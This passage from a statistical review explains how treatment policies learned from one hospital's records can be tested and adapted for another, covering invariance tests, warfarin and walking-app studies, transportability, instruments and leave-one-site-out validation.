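5. Subtract the predicted reward from the actual one for each record, and test whether these residuals differ between hospitals. Accept S if the difference is not statistically significant.
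6. Repeat the test for every other set.
7. For each accepted set, learn the best policy that uses only that set and estimate its value. Choose the policy with the highest estimate. If no set passes, the method returns no policy.

In the example, a coin toss could serve as the test policy for patient weight. Records in which the dose agreed with the patient's score then get a resampling weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the others get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The resampled records contain about equal numbers of each kind, so the average reward is close to 0 at both hospitals and patient weight passes the test.

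Importance weighting alone would not be enough for the test, because the test compares whole sets of residuals and its result is not a weighted average of individual records. In step 7, however, Saengkyongam and colleagues fit the reward model on the original records and weight each one by 1/π₀(Aᵢ | Xᵢ). They use the full context in π₀ because doctors may have relied on variables outside S.

Thams and colleagues prove that resampling preserves the test's error rate in large samples, so a test at the 5 per cent level rejects a truly invariant set at most 5 per cent of the time. The result requires that the weights do not vary too much and that the resample grows more slowly than √n, where n is the number of records. They show that no resampling scheme can avoid the second condition. This limits the benefit of extra records, since 81 times as many records raise √n only ninefold.

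### The choice of test policy

In theory, the analyst needs only one test policy for each set, because a set that is invariant under one policy that uses it is invariant under all such policies. But some test policies make instability much easier to detect in practice.

Suppose the candidate set contains only the marker score, and half the records come from each hospital. If the test policy gives everyone the high dose, a higher score predicts a higher reward at one hospital and a lower reward at the other. These relationships cancel in the merged sample, so the fitted model predicts 0 for everyone. The residuals then have the same distribution at both hospitals, and the unstable score passes the test. If the test policy gives the high dose only when the score is positive, the average residual is 0.564 at one hospital and −0.564 at the other, which is easy to detect.

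Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore suggest searching for the test policy that gives the smallest p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the set were invariant. The search uses one half of the records and the final test uses the other, so that chance differences found in the search don't distort the result. Testing each action separately, with a policy that always chooses it, takes less computation but requires a correction for the number of tests. This prevents differences under one action from cancelling those under another, but it would still miss the reversal in the example.

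### Too many sets to test

With d recorded variables there are 2ᵈ sets to test, or 1,024 sets for 10 variables, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models*, a 2025 paper on prediction from health records, describes similar searches as too slow for any reasonable data analysis and replaces the search with an approximation that a computer can solve quickly.

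Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest two shortcuts for policies. One is to discard variables that don't help predict the reward, for example with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. With unlimited data, this doesn't change the result as long as the best invariant set lies within the reward's Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes all the others redundant for predicting the reward. It is less safe with real data. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (2026) points out that the Lasso and tree-based methods choose variables by their individual correlation with the outcome, so the variables they keep may not contain all the relevant information. Screening also doesn't protect against instability, since it would usually keep the marker score.

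The other shortcut is a greedy search that starts from the empty set and adds or removes one variable at a time. If any neighbouring sets pass the test, the search moves to the one with the highest estimated reward; otherwise, it moves to the neighbour with the largest p-value. With 20 variables, each step requires only 20 tests, but the search may never reach the best set.

### Testing for stable effects

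The test for effect-invariance has to ignore differences in baseline reward and detect differences in what the treatment adds. For two hospitals and a treatment that patients either receive (A = 1) or do not (A = 0), the model behind it is

R = m_e(x) + (A − q) · (β₀ + β₁x) + (A − q) · H · (b₀ + b₁x) + noise

Here m_e(x) is a baseline that can differ between hospitals, and q is a treatment probability that the analyst chooses, such as 0.5. H is 1 for hospital 2 and 0 for hospital 1. The treatment effect is β₀ + β₁x at hospital 1, and b₀ and b₁ measure how much it differs at hospital 2. If the set is effect-invariant, b₀ and b₁ are both zero.

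The analyst fits the model with importance weights and applies a Wald test, which compares the estimates of b₀ and b₁ with their statistical uncertainty. For a single coefficient, the test statistic is the squared ratio of the estimate to its standard error, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Subtracting q from A and weighting the records keep the estimated treatment effect accurate in large samples even if the baseline model is wrong.

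Saengkyongam and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on only one simulated sample from their opening example, in which treatment adds 1 + x to the reward in both environments but baseline rewards differ. The tests correctly rejected full invariance (p = 0.01) and correctly did not reject effect-invariance (p = 0.64).

The Wald test assumes that the treatment effect is linear in the context. A second test drops this assumption by using the doubly robust correction to give each patient a score:

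O = r̂(x, 1) − r̂(x, 0) + A · (R − r̂(x, 1)) / π̂(x) − (1 − A) · (R − r̂(x, 0)) / (1 − π̂(x))

where π̂(x) is the estimated probability of treatment. Suppose the model predicts a 60 per cent chance of recovery with treatment and 50 per cent without, and a quarter of such patients receive treatment. A treated patient who recovers then has a score of 0.1 + 0.4/0.25 = 1.7, and one who does not has a score of 0.1 − 0.6/0.25 = −2.3. Individual scores are very noisy, but their average is a doubly robust estimate of the treatment effect. The analyst then tests whether the average score differs between hospitals among patients with the same x_S.

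In simulations with 1,000 to 8,000 records from two environments, both tests rejected the one effect-invariant set at about the intended rate of 5 per cent when their assumptions held. The Wald test became unreliable when the treatment effect was nonlinear. When the effect was linear, it detected unstable sets more often than the doubly robust test, though only slightly more often if the baseline was nonlinear.

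### Tests on simulated hospitals

Saengkyongam and colleagues tested their 2021 method on a version of the dosing example with three actions. They first assumed the analyst knew which variable was stable. Using 10,000 records, they trained one policy on that variable alone and another on both variables, then evaluated them in environments not used for training. The regret of the policy that used both variables grew very large in some environments far from the training data, while the other policy's regret stayed bounded. This happened with both two and six training environments.

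They then checked whether the test could find the stable variable without help. They repeated the experiment 500 times at each of five sample sizes from 1,000 to 81,000 records. The test accepted the invariant set at a high rate at every sample size. It also accepted the three other sets fairly often in small samples, but less often as the number of records grew. For the same total number of records, the test rejected unstable sets more often when the records came from many environments than from few.

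These results confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold and data are plentiful. With two recorded variables, the method had only four sets to test, so the simulations provide little evidence about searches over many variables.

### Warfarin doses on four continents

The warfarin study described earlier applied the method to real patient data, training on three clusters of research groups and testing on the fourth. The data do not include where patients lived, so Saengkyongam and colleagues clustered the groups by the racial mix of their patients as a proxy for continent.

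The policy chose a low, medium or high dose. The data include each patient's ideal dose, so the researchers could calculate the reward of every choice, but they gave the learning methods only the reward for the recorded dose. They generated the recorded doses with a logging policy based on body mass index. The paper defines the reward as the distance between the ideal dose and the median dose of the chosen category, which would favour the worst choice. A minus sign is probably missing, since the logging policy in the same study favours small distances.

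The researchers kept the 10 variables that best predicted the ideal dose, including two genetic factors, and compared three ways of learning a policy:

- The invariant method took the 20 sets with the largest p-values and kept the three with the highest estimated reward.
- A predictive method kept the three sets with the highest estimated reward, whatever their p-values.
- A third method used all the variables.

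The invariant method did no better or worse than the others on the original data. It did not strictly follow the steps above, because it kept the 20 candidates with the largest p-values even if the test would have rejected some of them.

The researchers also used the test to look for causes of the reward. If every invariant set contains a certain variable, that variable probably influences the reward, directly or indirectly. No variable appeared in every set that the test accepted as invariant, which can happen when variables are strongly correlated. From a weaker analysis, they concluded that race, the VKORC1 gene, or both influence the reward.

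A second experiment introduced the problem that the method is meant to solve. It replaced the two genetic factors in the records with a single variable calculated from them, whose relation to the genes differed between clusters. This variable resembles the marker score, and the artificial logging policy used it too. The invariant method now did better than both alternatives in most test clusters, and almost as well as a version in which the variable to leave out was specified in advance.

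The exception was cluster 3, where the method failed to exclude the unstable variable. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that the variable may not have differed enough among the other three clusters for the test to detect the instability. The study also used the test that needs less computation, which checks each dose separately and can miss some kinds of instability.

Even so, among sets that performed about equally well in training, those with higher p-values tended to do better in the test cluster. The experiment shows that the method can help when a strong unstable variable is present, but not how often real records contain one.

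### Suggestions to take a walk

Saengkyongam and colleagues tested effect-invariance on HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial of a phone app that encouraged 37 adults to walk. Up to five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion, so no hidden variable could have influenced the choice of action. The reward was the logarithm of the step count over the next 30 minutes. The researchers treated each user as an environment and left out those who never interacted with the app, which left 27 users with about 160 decisions each.

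Four variables could change the effect of a suggestion: the time of day, the user's location, how much the user's step count had varied recently, and how often the user engaged with the app. The test for full invariance rejected every set of these variables, while the test for effect-invariance accepted five sets.

| Accepted set | p-value |
|---|---|
| Time | 0.61 |
| Time and step variation | 0.58 |
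| Step variation | 0.53 |
| Time and location | 0.09 |
| Time, location and step variation | 0.08 |

Every set that included engagement had a p-value close to zero, so suggestions seem to affect equally engaged users differently. The evidence on location is less clear, because two sets containing it passed narrowly but location alone did not pass.

The trial had ended, so the researchers could not test a new policy on its participants. Instead, they left out one user at a time, learned a policy from the other 26, and simulated 1,000 decisions for the remaining user with a linear model fitted to that user's data. For 17 of the 27 users, the effect-invariant policy did better than a policy using all four variables. The average improvement was slight, but a signed-rank test, which also accounts for the sizes of the differences, gave a p-value of 0.008.

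If the two policies were equally good, the first would do better for at least 17 of 27 users about 12 per cent of the time. The low p-value therefore depends on the first policy's gains being larger than its losses. The p-value is probably also too low, because any two of the 27 training sets share 25 users, so the results are not independent. The simulated users also responded according to a linear model, as the Wald test assumes, so the evaluation could not reveal problems caused by nonlinear effects.

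### Accepted does not mean stable

A set may pass because the test could not detect its instability. The 5 per cent error rate limits how often the test rejects stable sets, but not how often it accepts unstable ones, which is the more dangerous mistake for patients at a new hospital.

In the dosing example, the amount of data needed to detect the instability depends heavily on the values of g at the two hospitals. Suppose the analyst tests the marker score with the policy that gives the high dose when the score is positive. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the instability, the resampled data must contain about 20 patients per hospital if g is 1 at one hospital and −1 at the other, but about 1,500 if g is 1 and 2. The theory limits how fast the resample can grow rather than its exact size, but if the resample could be no larger than √n, the first case would require a few hundred original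 records per hospital and the second more than two million.

An analyst with records from hospitals where g is 1 and 2 could therefore easily accept the score, and the resulting policy would harm patients in hospitals where g = −1.

The method's last step makes this worse, because it chooses the accepted set with the highest estimated reward, and an unstable variable that is useful at the training hospitals raises that estimate. Suppose there are 10 unstable sets and the test has an 80 per cent chance of rejecting each one. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one set passes would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because the sets overlap and the tests use the same records, but a search over a thousand sets gives many chances for such a mistake. The analyst could reject sets at a higher p-value, such as 0.2, but this would also discard more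 stable sets.

Even a perfect test accepts the score if g = 1 at every observed hospital, as in the example at the end of the previous section. Variety among hospitals therefore matters more than their number, so an analyst who can choose where to collect data should look for hospitals with different laboratories, populations and practices.

### Does invariance beat pooling in prediction?

There is much more evidence about prediction than about policies. Most of it concerns neural networks and methods that do not select variables. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) describes three such methods that researchers have applied to intensive care. CORAL trains a network so that its internal activations are similar across hospitals, Fishr does the same for the gradients used to train it, and GroupDRO gives more weight to the hospitals where the network performs worst. These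 methods have the same aim as the invariance test but work differently, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* is the best-known challenge to such methods. It compared algorithms on seven multi-environment datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training on the merged data performed at least as well as the best existing methods. The paper also argues that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because nobody can tune it on data from an unseen environment. The invariance test needs such a rule too, since its user must choose a significance level, a test policy and a resample size.

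Pooling and many of its alternatives fail when a misleading cue reverses. In ColoredMNIST, a standard test, a model must sort handwritten digits into two classes, and the colour of each digit is a strong but unreliable cue. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports these accuracies for pooling, two well-known alternatives and the method it proposes. Each column shows the accuracy in one environment after training on the other two.

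| Method | Colour 90% positive | Colour 80% positive | Colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 67.8% | 69.1% | 21.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 68.2% | 69.8% | 21.5% |
| GroupDRO | 68.0% | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| Direct-effect risk minimization | 67.7% | 68.6% | 59.9% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the first three methods did much worse than guessing when the colour reversed. Eleven other established methods scored between 20.3 and 27.6 per cent in that environment. The proposed method did far better there and lost little in the other environments, which shows that the two training environments contained enough information to reduce reliance on colour.

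*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows that the choice of training environments matters a lot. Adding another environment where colour had its usual meaning left a large gap between the worst and the typical accuracy, but adding one where that meaning was reversed made the gap much smaller for all the standard methods tested. In the dosing example, adding the reversed environment corresponds to adding records from a hospital with a negative g.

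Results on clinical data are similar. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial cues that reversed in the test environment. The specialised methods did significantly better than pooling only when the cue was so strong that the pooled model relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the cue.

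Defenders of invariance reply that most benchmarks do not contain the problem it is meant to solve. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that ColoredMNIST is the only dataset in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* with explicit misleading cues. ColoredMNIST does reverse a relation found in training, but *Spawrious* considers it too simple to represent realistic cues. Another widely used benchmark tests models on images taken several years after the training images, but does not reverse the relations found in training. If nothing important reverses, pooling should do well, as it did on the original warfarin data.

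*Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* used health records from the American research programme All of Us to predict end-stage kidney disease. Its invariant methods predicted best in environments that had supplied no training data, even when the researchers had corrupted part of the training data. The evidence covers one disease and one set of records, and it comes from a paper testing its own methods. It also concerns prediction, where any unstable relation with the outcome can cause errors. A treatment policy can tolerate such a relation if it affects the baseline reward but leaves the treatment effect unchanged, so results on invariant prediction, good or bad, do not carry over directly to policies.

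## What can data from the new setting add?

A policy based only on stable variables needs no outcomes from the new hospital, but it loses any useful information in the other variables, and it can do harm if those stable variables are not stable there. Most hospitals have at least their own patient records, and they may also have outcomes under the current treatment or from a small trial of the new one.

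### Patient records without outcomes

Patient records are enough to correct for context shift, in which the mix of patients changes but patients with the same record respond as before. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, worked out how to do this for offline policies. The analyst multiplies each old record's policy weight by a context weight

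ρ(x) = p′(x) / p(x)

In the earlier example, 50 per cent of the original hospital's patients were severe cases, compared with 90 per cent at the new one. Severe cases therefore get a context weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and mild ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimated recovery rate if everyone received the drug is then (1.8 × 8/0.32 + 0.2 × 4/0.08)/100 = 0.55, which is correct for the new hospital.

With many context variables, the analyst has to estimate ρ. Kato and colleagues fit it to the two sets of patient records by least squares and build it into the doubly robust estimator:

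V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ ρ̂(Xᵢ) wᵢ (Rᵢ − r̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) + (1/m) Σⱼ r̂(Zⱼ, π)

Here Z₁ to Z_m are the contexts of the new hospital's patients. In large samples, the estimate is correct if either the reward model or the product of the two weights is correct. Randomised treatment guarantees less than it did without a shift, because the analyst knows the treatment probabilities but can still get ρ wrong.

Unequal weights make a sample less informative. A common measure of this loss of information is the effective sample size, (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ², where vᵢ is a record's total weight. The example has 20 treated patients, 16 severe and 4 mild.

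| Severe cases where the policy will be used | Weight of a severe case | Weight of a mild case | Effective number of treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (original hospital) | 3.1 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 2.5 | 18.8 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 22.5 | 4.9 |

A shift towards severe cases helps here because the clinicians usually treated those patients. With a shift towards mild cases, the 20 patients provide about as much information as 5 would. If one of the four mild patients had not recovered, the estimate would have fallen by 22.5 points.

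Kato and colleagues also derive the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples:

(1/n) E[ ρ(X)² w² Var(R | X, A) ] + (1/m) Var[ q(Z) ]

where q(z) is the policy's expected reward for a patient with context z. The first term is the noise in the old outcomes, multiplied by the squared weights. Collecting more patient records at the new hospital reduces only the second term, which reflects uncertainty about the patient mix.

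The policy with the highest estimated value has regret of order 1/√n if the errors in the reward model and both weights shrink faster than n^(−1/4). In tests on satellite-image data, this method's policies averaged rewards of 0.65 to 0.72, compared with 0.47 to 0.66 for the direct method and 0.42 to 0.48 for importance weighting. All three methods corrected for the shift, so the comparison does not measure how much a hospital would gain by correcting for it.

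The new patient records let the analyst check coverage, because they will reveal any kind of patient missing from the old data. The analyst can also check ρ, because the reweighted old patients should match the new ones in average age, laboratory values and so on. But the records cannot show whether patients with the same record respond the same way in both settings. The dosing hospitals with g = 1 and g = −1 have identical distributions of the marker score, so they would pass both checks.

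### Combining hospitals that each match in part

If responses do differ, knowing which part of the process differs can still help. In transportability theory, the analyst draws a causal graph and marks every variable whose equation may differ between an old hospital and the new one. The analyst then checks which paths in the graph are blocked to determine which quantities carry over. Liao and colleagues apply this theory when no single old hospital matches the new one, but two each match it in part.

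Let W be the severity of a patient's illness, which a laboratory test reveals only after treatment has to begin. The old files contain W, but the policy cannot use it. Treatment does not affect W. The expected reward of action a at the new hospital is then

Q′(x, a) = Σ_w Q₁(x, a, w) · p₂(w | x)

The first factor is the mean reward at source 1 for patients with context x, action a and severity w. The second is the share of patients with context x at source 2 who have severity w. Source 1 has to match the new hospital only in how patients respond, and source 2 only in the share of severe cases.

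At source 1, treatment cures 90 per cent of mild cases and 30 per cent of severe ones. Without treatment, 70 per cent of mild cases and 50 per cent of severe ones recover. Only 20 per cent of source 1's patients are severe cases. Source 2 has 70 per cent severe cases, like the new hospital, but uses a different dose that cures 60 per cent of them. Its other recovery rates are the same as source 1's.

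| | Severe cases | Recover if all treated | Recover if none treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 20% | 78% | 66% |
| Source 2 | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| New hospital, by the formula | 70% | 48% | 56% |

Treatment looks beneficial in each source on its own, and it would in a merged file too. But treating everyone at the new hospital would lower the recovery rate by 8 points.

If treatment changes W, as when W is the drug's level in the blood, the second factor becomes p₂(w | x, a). For more complicated graphs, Liao and colleagues use an existing algorithm that finds a formula whenever the assumed graph and available data permit one, and otherwise returns a failure.

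The new hospital can test a sample of its own patients to check or replace source 2's figure for the share of severe cases. The decision is not very sensitive to this figure, because treating everyone is worse than treating nobody whenever more than half of patients are severe cases. It is more sensitive to the recovery rates from source 1, which the hospital cannot check without outcome data. If treatment there cured 42 per cent of severe cases instead of 30, treating everyone would be slightly better.

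### When doctors acted on unrecorded information

The formula also requires correct recovery rates from source 1. The recorded rates are wrong if doctors there chose treatments using information they did not write down. Liao and colleagues correct for this with instruments, which are recorded variables that influence treatment but have no other connection to the outcome.

Drug supply might be an instrumental variable. Suppose that on days when the ward has plenty of the drug, 60 per cent of patients receive it and 66 per cent recover, while on other days 20 per cent receive it and 62 per cent recover. If the two groups of patients are otherwise alike and the drug helps everyone equally, the 40-point increase in treatment caused the 4-point increase in recovery, so the drug raises the chance of recovery by 4/40, or 10 percentage points. This estimate is correct even if treated patients do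 worse in the raw records because doctors treat the sickest.

The general method uses one instrument for the treatment, Z₁, and another for the side variable W, Z₂, because hidden factors may influence both. It looks for a function h whose prediction errors average zero at every value of the instruments:

E₁[ R − h(W, A, X) | Z₁, Z₂ ] = 0

This function then replaces Q₁ in the two-source formula. When treatment changes W, source 2 needs a correction too, and the instruments also serve as proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about hidden ones. For example, a patient who received the drug on a day when it was scarce was probably sicker than the chart suggests.

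Several assumptions have to hold:

- The instruments must be unrelated to the hidden factors among patients with the same context. The records cannot establish this. Drug shortages might coincide with epidemics, for example.
- Hidden factors must change the reward by the same amount under every action. The dosing example violates this, since fast clearance helps on one dose and hurts on the other.
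- The instruments must vary enough to distinguish any two candidate functions h, a condition called completeness. Analysts can at least check in the source records that the instruments move treatment and W.
- If a hidden factor links the context to the reward, source 1 must generate the context in the same way as the new hospital. A marker score whose meaning reverses breaks this condition, so the method does not solve that problem.

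Liao and colleagues allow for estimation error by keeping every function that fits the equations nearly as well as the best one. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. For simple linear models with adequate coverage, regret shrinks at the usual 1/√N rate, where N is the size of the smallest dataset.

The paper tested the method only on simulated data that met the method's assumptions. With 16,000 records per source, the method's error in the estimated rewards was 0.085 and still falling, while the errors of simpler methods levelled off.

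| Method | Error in estimated rewards |
|---|---|
| Both sources, with instruments | 0.085 |
| Source 1 only, with instruments | 0.24 |
| Both sources, without instruments | 0.30 |
| Merged file, no correction | 0.31 |
| Source 2 only, with instruments | 0.37 |

Both corrections were therefore necessary in this simulation, but they need a lot of data. With 250 records per source, the full method's error was about 1.7, far above the levels where the simpler methods' errors leveled off. The experiments do not show how often real hospital records contain two usable instruments.

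### Outcomes under current treatment only

A hospital that has not yet introduced a drug has outcomes for untreated patients. It can use these outcomes to check half of the assumption behind reweighting, namely whether untreated patients with the same record do equally well at both hospitals.

If they do not, Bateni and colleagues propose learning a transformation that maps untreated patients at the old hospital to untreated patients at the new one, then applying it to the old hospital's treated patients. The transformation must match patients on "anchor" variables that mean the same thing at both hospitals, such as age.

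Suppose untreated patients stay 10 days on average at the old hospital and 8 at the new one, and treated patients stay 7 days on average at the old one. If the new hospital shortens every stay by 2 days, treated patients there will stay 5 days on average, but if it shortens every stay by a fifth, they will stay 5.6. Both rules fit the untreated averages, but only the second reduces the spread of the stays, so the full distribution of untreated stays at each hospital can help tell them apart.

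The method assumes that the same transformation applies to treated patients. This is plausible if the new hospital has better nursing for everyone, but not if it would give the drug differently. Bateni and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify this assumption, because the data include no treated patients from the new hospital.

### A few outcomes under the new treatment

A small trial at the new hospital provides the missing outcomes, though perhaps too few to learn a policy from them alone. Saengkyongam and colleagues extend their work on effect-invariance to this case, which they call few-shot generalisation. Their method uses the old records to estimate the treatment effect given the stable variables, and the new outcomes to estimate how the remaining variables modify that effect at the new hospital.

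For two actions and linear effects, the estimated effect at the new hospital is

τ′(x) = τ(x_S) + θ · ( x_N − E′[X_N | x_S] )

Here x_S are the stable variables, x_N are the others, and τ(x_S) is the effect learned from the old hospitals. The bracket measures how far a patient's other variables are from the new hospital's average for patients with the same x_S. Estimating that average needs only patient records, so θ is the only part that needs new outcomes. Because the bracket averages to zero for any given x_S, the correction leaves the stable effect unchanged on average.

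Consider the dosing example with the laboratory test X₃, which measures clearance speed equally well everywhere. Given the test alone, the high dose's advantage is x₃. At a hospital where g = −1, the average marker score for patients with test result x₃ is −x₃/2 and the correct θ is −2/3, so

τ′(x) = x₃ − (2/3)(x₁ + x₃/2)

The test-only rule would give the high dose to a patient with a test result of 0.5 and a marker score of 2, but the local formula equals −1, so this patient should get the low dose. Using the score correctly raises the policy's value from 0.564 to 0.651. In this example, the change can also be detected from patient records before any outcomes arrive, because the correlation between score and test is 0.5 where g = 1 and −0.5 where g = −1.

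The more variables are stable, the more estimation the new hospital avoids. With 20 stable variables and one unstable one, the hospital needs to estimate one coefficient from its outcomes instead of 21. Saengkyongam and colleagues describe the method but report no experiment that tests it.

With outcome data, the hospital can check whether the supposedly stable effect holds locally, but a small trial is a weak check. In an earlier example, a drug raised recovery from 60 to 70 per cent at one hospital and lowered it from 60 to 50 at another. Even if the second hospital knew the first one's effect exactly, a trial with 50 patients in each group would detect this reversal only about half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the trial would need about 190 patients in total, all with similar records.

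### Old records or a fresh start?

Retraining from scratch requires no assumptions about the old hospitals, but the estimates are noisy at first. In the trial with 50 patients per group, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 10 points, so an effect taken from elsewhere that is wrong by 5 points would usually be closer to the truth. With 5,000 patients per group, the standard error falls to 1 point and the local estimate is more accurate.

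*Asymptotically Optimal Problem-Dependent Bandit Policies for Transfer Learning* (2025) makes this trade-off more precise for bandits without contexts. It assumes that the learner has old samples for each action and knows a limit, L, on how far the old and new reward distributions can differ. Old samples help most when they are numerous and L is small.

*Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) compared learning with and without old data on four actions whose true mean rewards were 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.35.

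| Old mean rewards | L | Actions the old data could rule out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58, 0.47, 0.42, 0.32 | 0.05 | 2, 3 and 4 | Regret stayed almost zero |
| 0.58, 0.56, 0.44, 0.34 | 0.07 | 3 and 4 | Action 2 still needed local trials |
| 0.50, 0.63, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.15 | None | About the same as starting from scratch |

If L limits the difference in mean reward, the pattern follows from addition. In the second case, action 3 can be worth at most 0.44 + 0.07 = 0.51 in the new setting, which is below 0.60, so the learner need not try it. The learner does have to try action 2, because it could be worth up to 0.63.

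Old data therefore did no harm in this experiment, even when they were useless, but only because L was large enough. An analyst who set L to 0.05 in the third case would conclude that action 1 is worth at most 0.55 and action 2 at least 0.58, and would wrongly prefer action 2. Nobody can check L from patient records alone. Local outcomes would eventually reveal the mistake, because action 2's average would settle near 0.50.

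The value of the old hospital's data also depends on how its doctors chose treatments. If they stopped using a treatment that seemed to work badly, the data contain few records of it. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* found that old data collected this way saved less exploration, because a learner needs many records of a poor action to rule it out.

These results concern learners that keep experimenting and ignore differences between patients, so they do not apply directly to a hospital that wants a fixed, personalised policy. HeartSteps, a walking-app project, is closer to that situation. Its second and third trials used Thompson sampling, which starts with a prior distribution over each action's effects and updates it as outcomes arrive. A stable set found in the first trial could inform that prior, but Saengkyongam and colleagues leave open how best to do this.

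## How can a policy be tested before it is used in a new setting?

A hospital considering a policy learned elsewhere will usually see an estimate of the policy's value, with a confidence interval, calculated from the original hospital's records. Even a narrow interval applies only to the policy's value at the original hospital, and its value at the new one can lie far outside that interval.

An insulin-dosing policy for patients recovering from heart surgery scored lower in external validation than in internal testing. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* trained the policy on 5,228 patients and estimated its average reward at 0.0 (interval −0.07 to 0.06) in internal testing and −0.63 (−0.74 to −0.52) in external validation on 649 patients. The clinicians' own decisions scored −1.29 internally and −1.02 externally, so the policy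 still did better, but its advantage fell from 1.29 to 0.39.

A statistically significant gain can be misleading even in the original setting. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. One standard evaluation found an improvement with a p-value of 0.0002, which the paper attributes to confounding. Under importance weighting, the effective sample size was only 0.21 per cent of the actual sample size.

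### Leaving out one site at a time

If the records come from several hospitals, an analyst can imitate a transfer with leave-one-site-out testing, which treats each hospital in turn as the new one. Saengkyongam and colleagues tested their warfarin policies this way, with clusters of research groups in place of hospitals. The procedure has five steps.

1. Set aside all the records from one hospital.
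2. Learn a policy from the other hospitals' records. Make every choice that depends on data, such as which variables to keep, without looking at the hospital set aside.
3. Estimate the policy's value at that hospital, using its own treatment probabilities, and compare it with the value of its clinicians' decisions. To estimate regret as well, learn a local policy from some of that hospital's records and compare the two policies on the rest.
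4. Repeat for every hospital.
5. Report each hospital's result with its interval, as well as the mean and the worst result.

A random split of data merged from several hospitals puts patients from every hospital in both the training and the test data. Zhao (2026) warns in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that such splits conceal differences between institutions and changes in practice over time.

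In the earlier merged dosing file, a fifth of the records came from hospitals with g = −1, and the learned rule had a value of 0.34 on a random split. If five hospitals of equal size had supplied that file, holding out one hospital at a time would give the same mean, but the lowest of the five values, −0.564, would show that the rule does harm at one of them.

The test can reveal a problem only if at least one of the hospitals has it. If the score's meaning is reversed at one hospital in ten, a random sample of five hospitals has a 59 per cent chance of including no such hospital. The analyst would need 29 hospitals for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Hospitals that share data are rarely a random sample and may have similar laboratories, patients and record systems.

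With many small hospitals, the worst result may be bad by chance. If a policy makes no difference at any of ten hospitals, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the worst estimate will be about 8 points below zero on average. Each hospital's confidence interval therefore matters, because it helps show whether a bad result could be due to chance. The results become too optimistic if the analyst tries several learning methods and keeps the one that does best on the hospitals left out. Checking the chosen method then requires another hospital that wasn't used to choose it.

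### When the records lack the recommended action

The third step is an off-policy evaluation, so it requires unconfoundedness and coverage at the held-out hospital. In Beijing, Pei and colleagues also tested a dosing neural network without retraining it on local patients. To evaluate it, they still had to fit local models of clinicians' behaviour and of outcomes, and constrain every policy to overlap with recorded practice. The results therefore apply to a locally adapted version of the policy.

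If a policy recommends treatments that the new hospital has rarely given, the hospital's records cannot provide a single reliable estimate of the policy's value. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, propose reporting an interval of values the policy could have under different assumptions about those treatments. They developed the method for simulated benchmarks, but the idea is easy to apply to a single decision.

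Suppose a policy would give 80 per cent of a hospital's patients well-recorded treatments, on which 75 per cent of them recover. It would give the other 20 per cent a drug that the hospital has never used for such patients. Half of the patients in this second group recover on the hospital's usual treatments.

| Assumption about patients given the unfamiliar drug | Recovery rate under the policy |
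|---|---|
| None recover | 60% |
| Half recover, as on the usual treatments | 70% |
| All recover | 80% |

The policy is certain to improve on current practice if fewer than 60 per cent of patients recover now, and certain not to if more than 80 per cent do. If the current rate is 72 per cent, the policy is worse as long as the unfamiliar drug is no better than the usual treatments, an assumption that Alif and colleagues call "no hidden benefit". They also report how much hidden benefit would overturn a conclusion. Here the largest possible benefit would raise the policy's recovery rate from 70 to 80 per cent, and a fifth of that benefit, or 2 points, would bring it level with current practice.

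Alif and colleagues applied the method to ICU-Sepsis, a simulated intensive-care unit that other researchers had built from the MIMIC-III records. Clinicians had used only about 13 per cent of the combinations of patient state and dose often enough for the simulator to estimate their effects. By default, the simulator gives a rare dose the average effect of the well-recorded ones. A policy of random doses then has a survival rate of 78.0 per cent, close to the clinicians' 78.2 per cent. If every rare dose is instead treated as fatal, survival falls to 0.8 per cent for random doses and 41.6 per cent for the clinicians.

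Among pairs of policies where at least one uses rare doses, the data alone showed which was better in only 6.6 per cent. Assuming no hidden benefit raised this to 46.3 per cent, but half of the additional conclusions would no longer hold if the hidden benefit exceeded 9 per cent of its maximum. The assumption is particularly doubtful when a hospital wants a policy from elsewhere because it uses a promising new drug, since the drug's benefit is what needs to be tested.

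The intervals do not account for errors in the estimated effects of well-recorded treatments. When Alif and colleagues used the true effects of those treatments in a sepsis simulator with known dynamics, none of 152,237 conclusions was wrong. When they estimated the effects from simulated records, 10.6 per cent of conclusions were wrong. Hiding whether patients had diabetes raised the error rate to 43.7 per cent in one test, but the rate was 9.8 per cent when they also hid blood glucose.

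### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for a clinical policy in six stages, each of which can rule out a different kind of failure.

| Stage | Typical evidence | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
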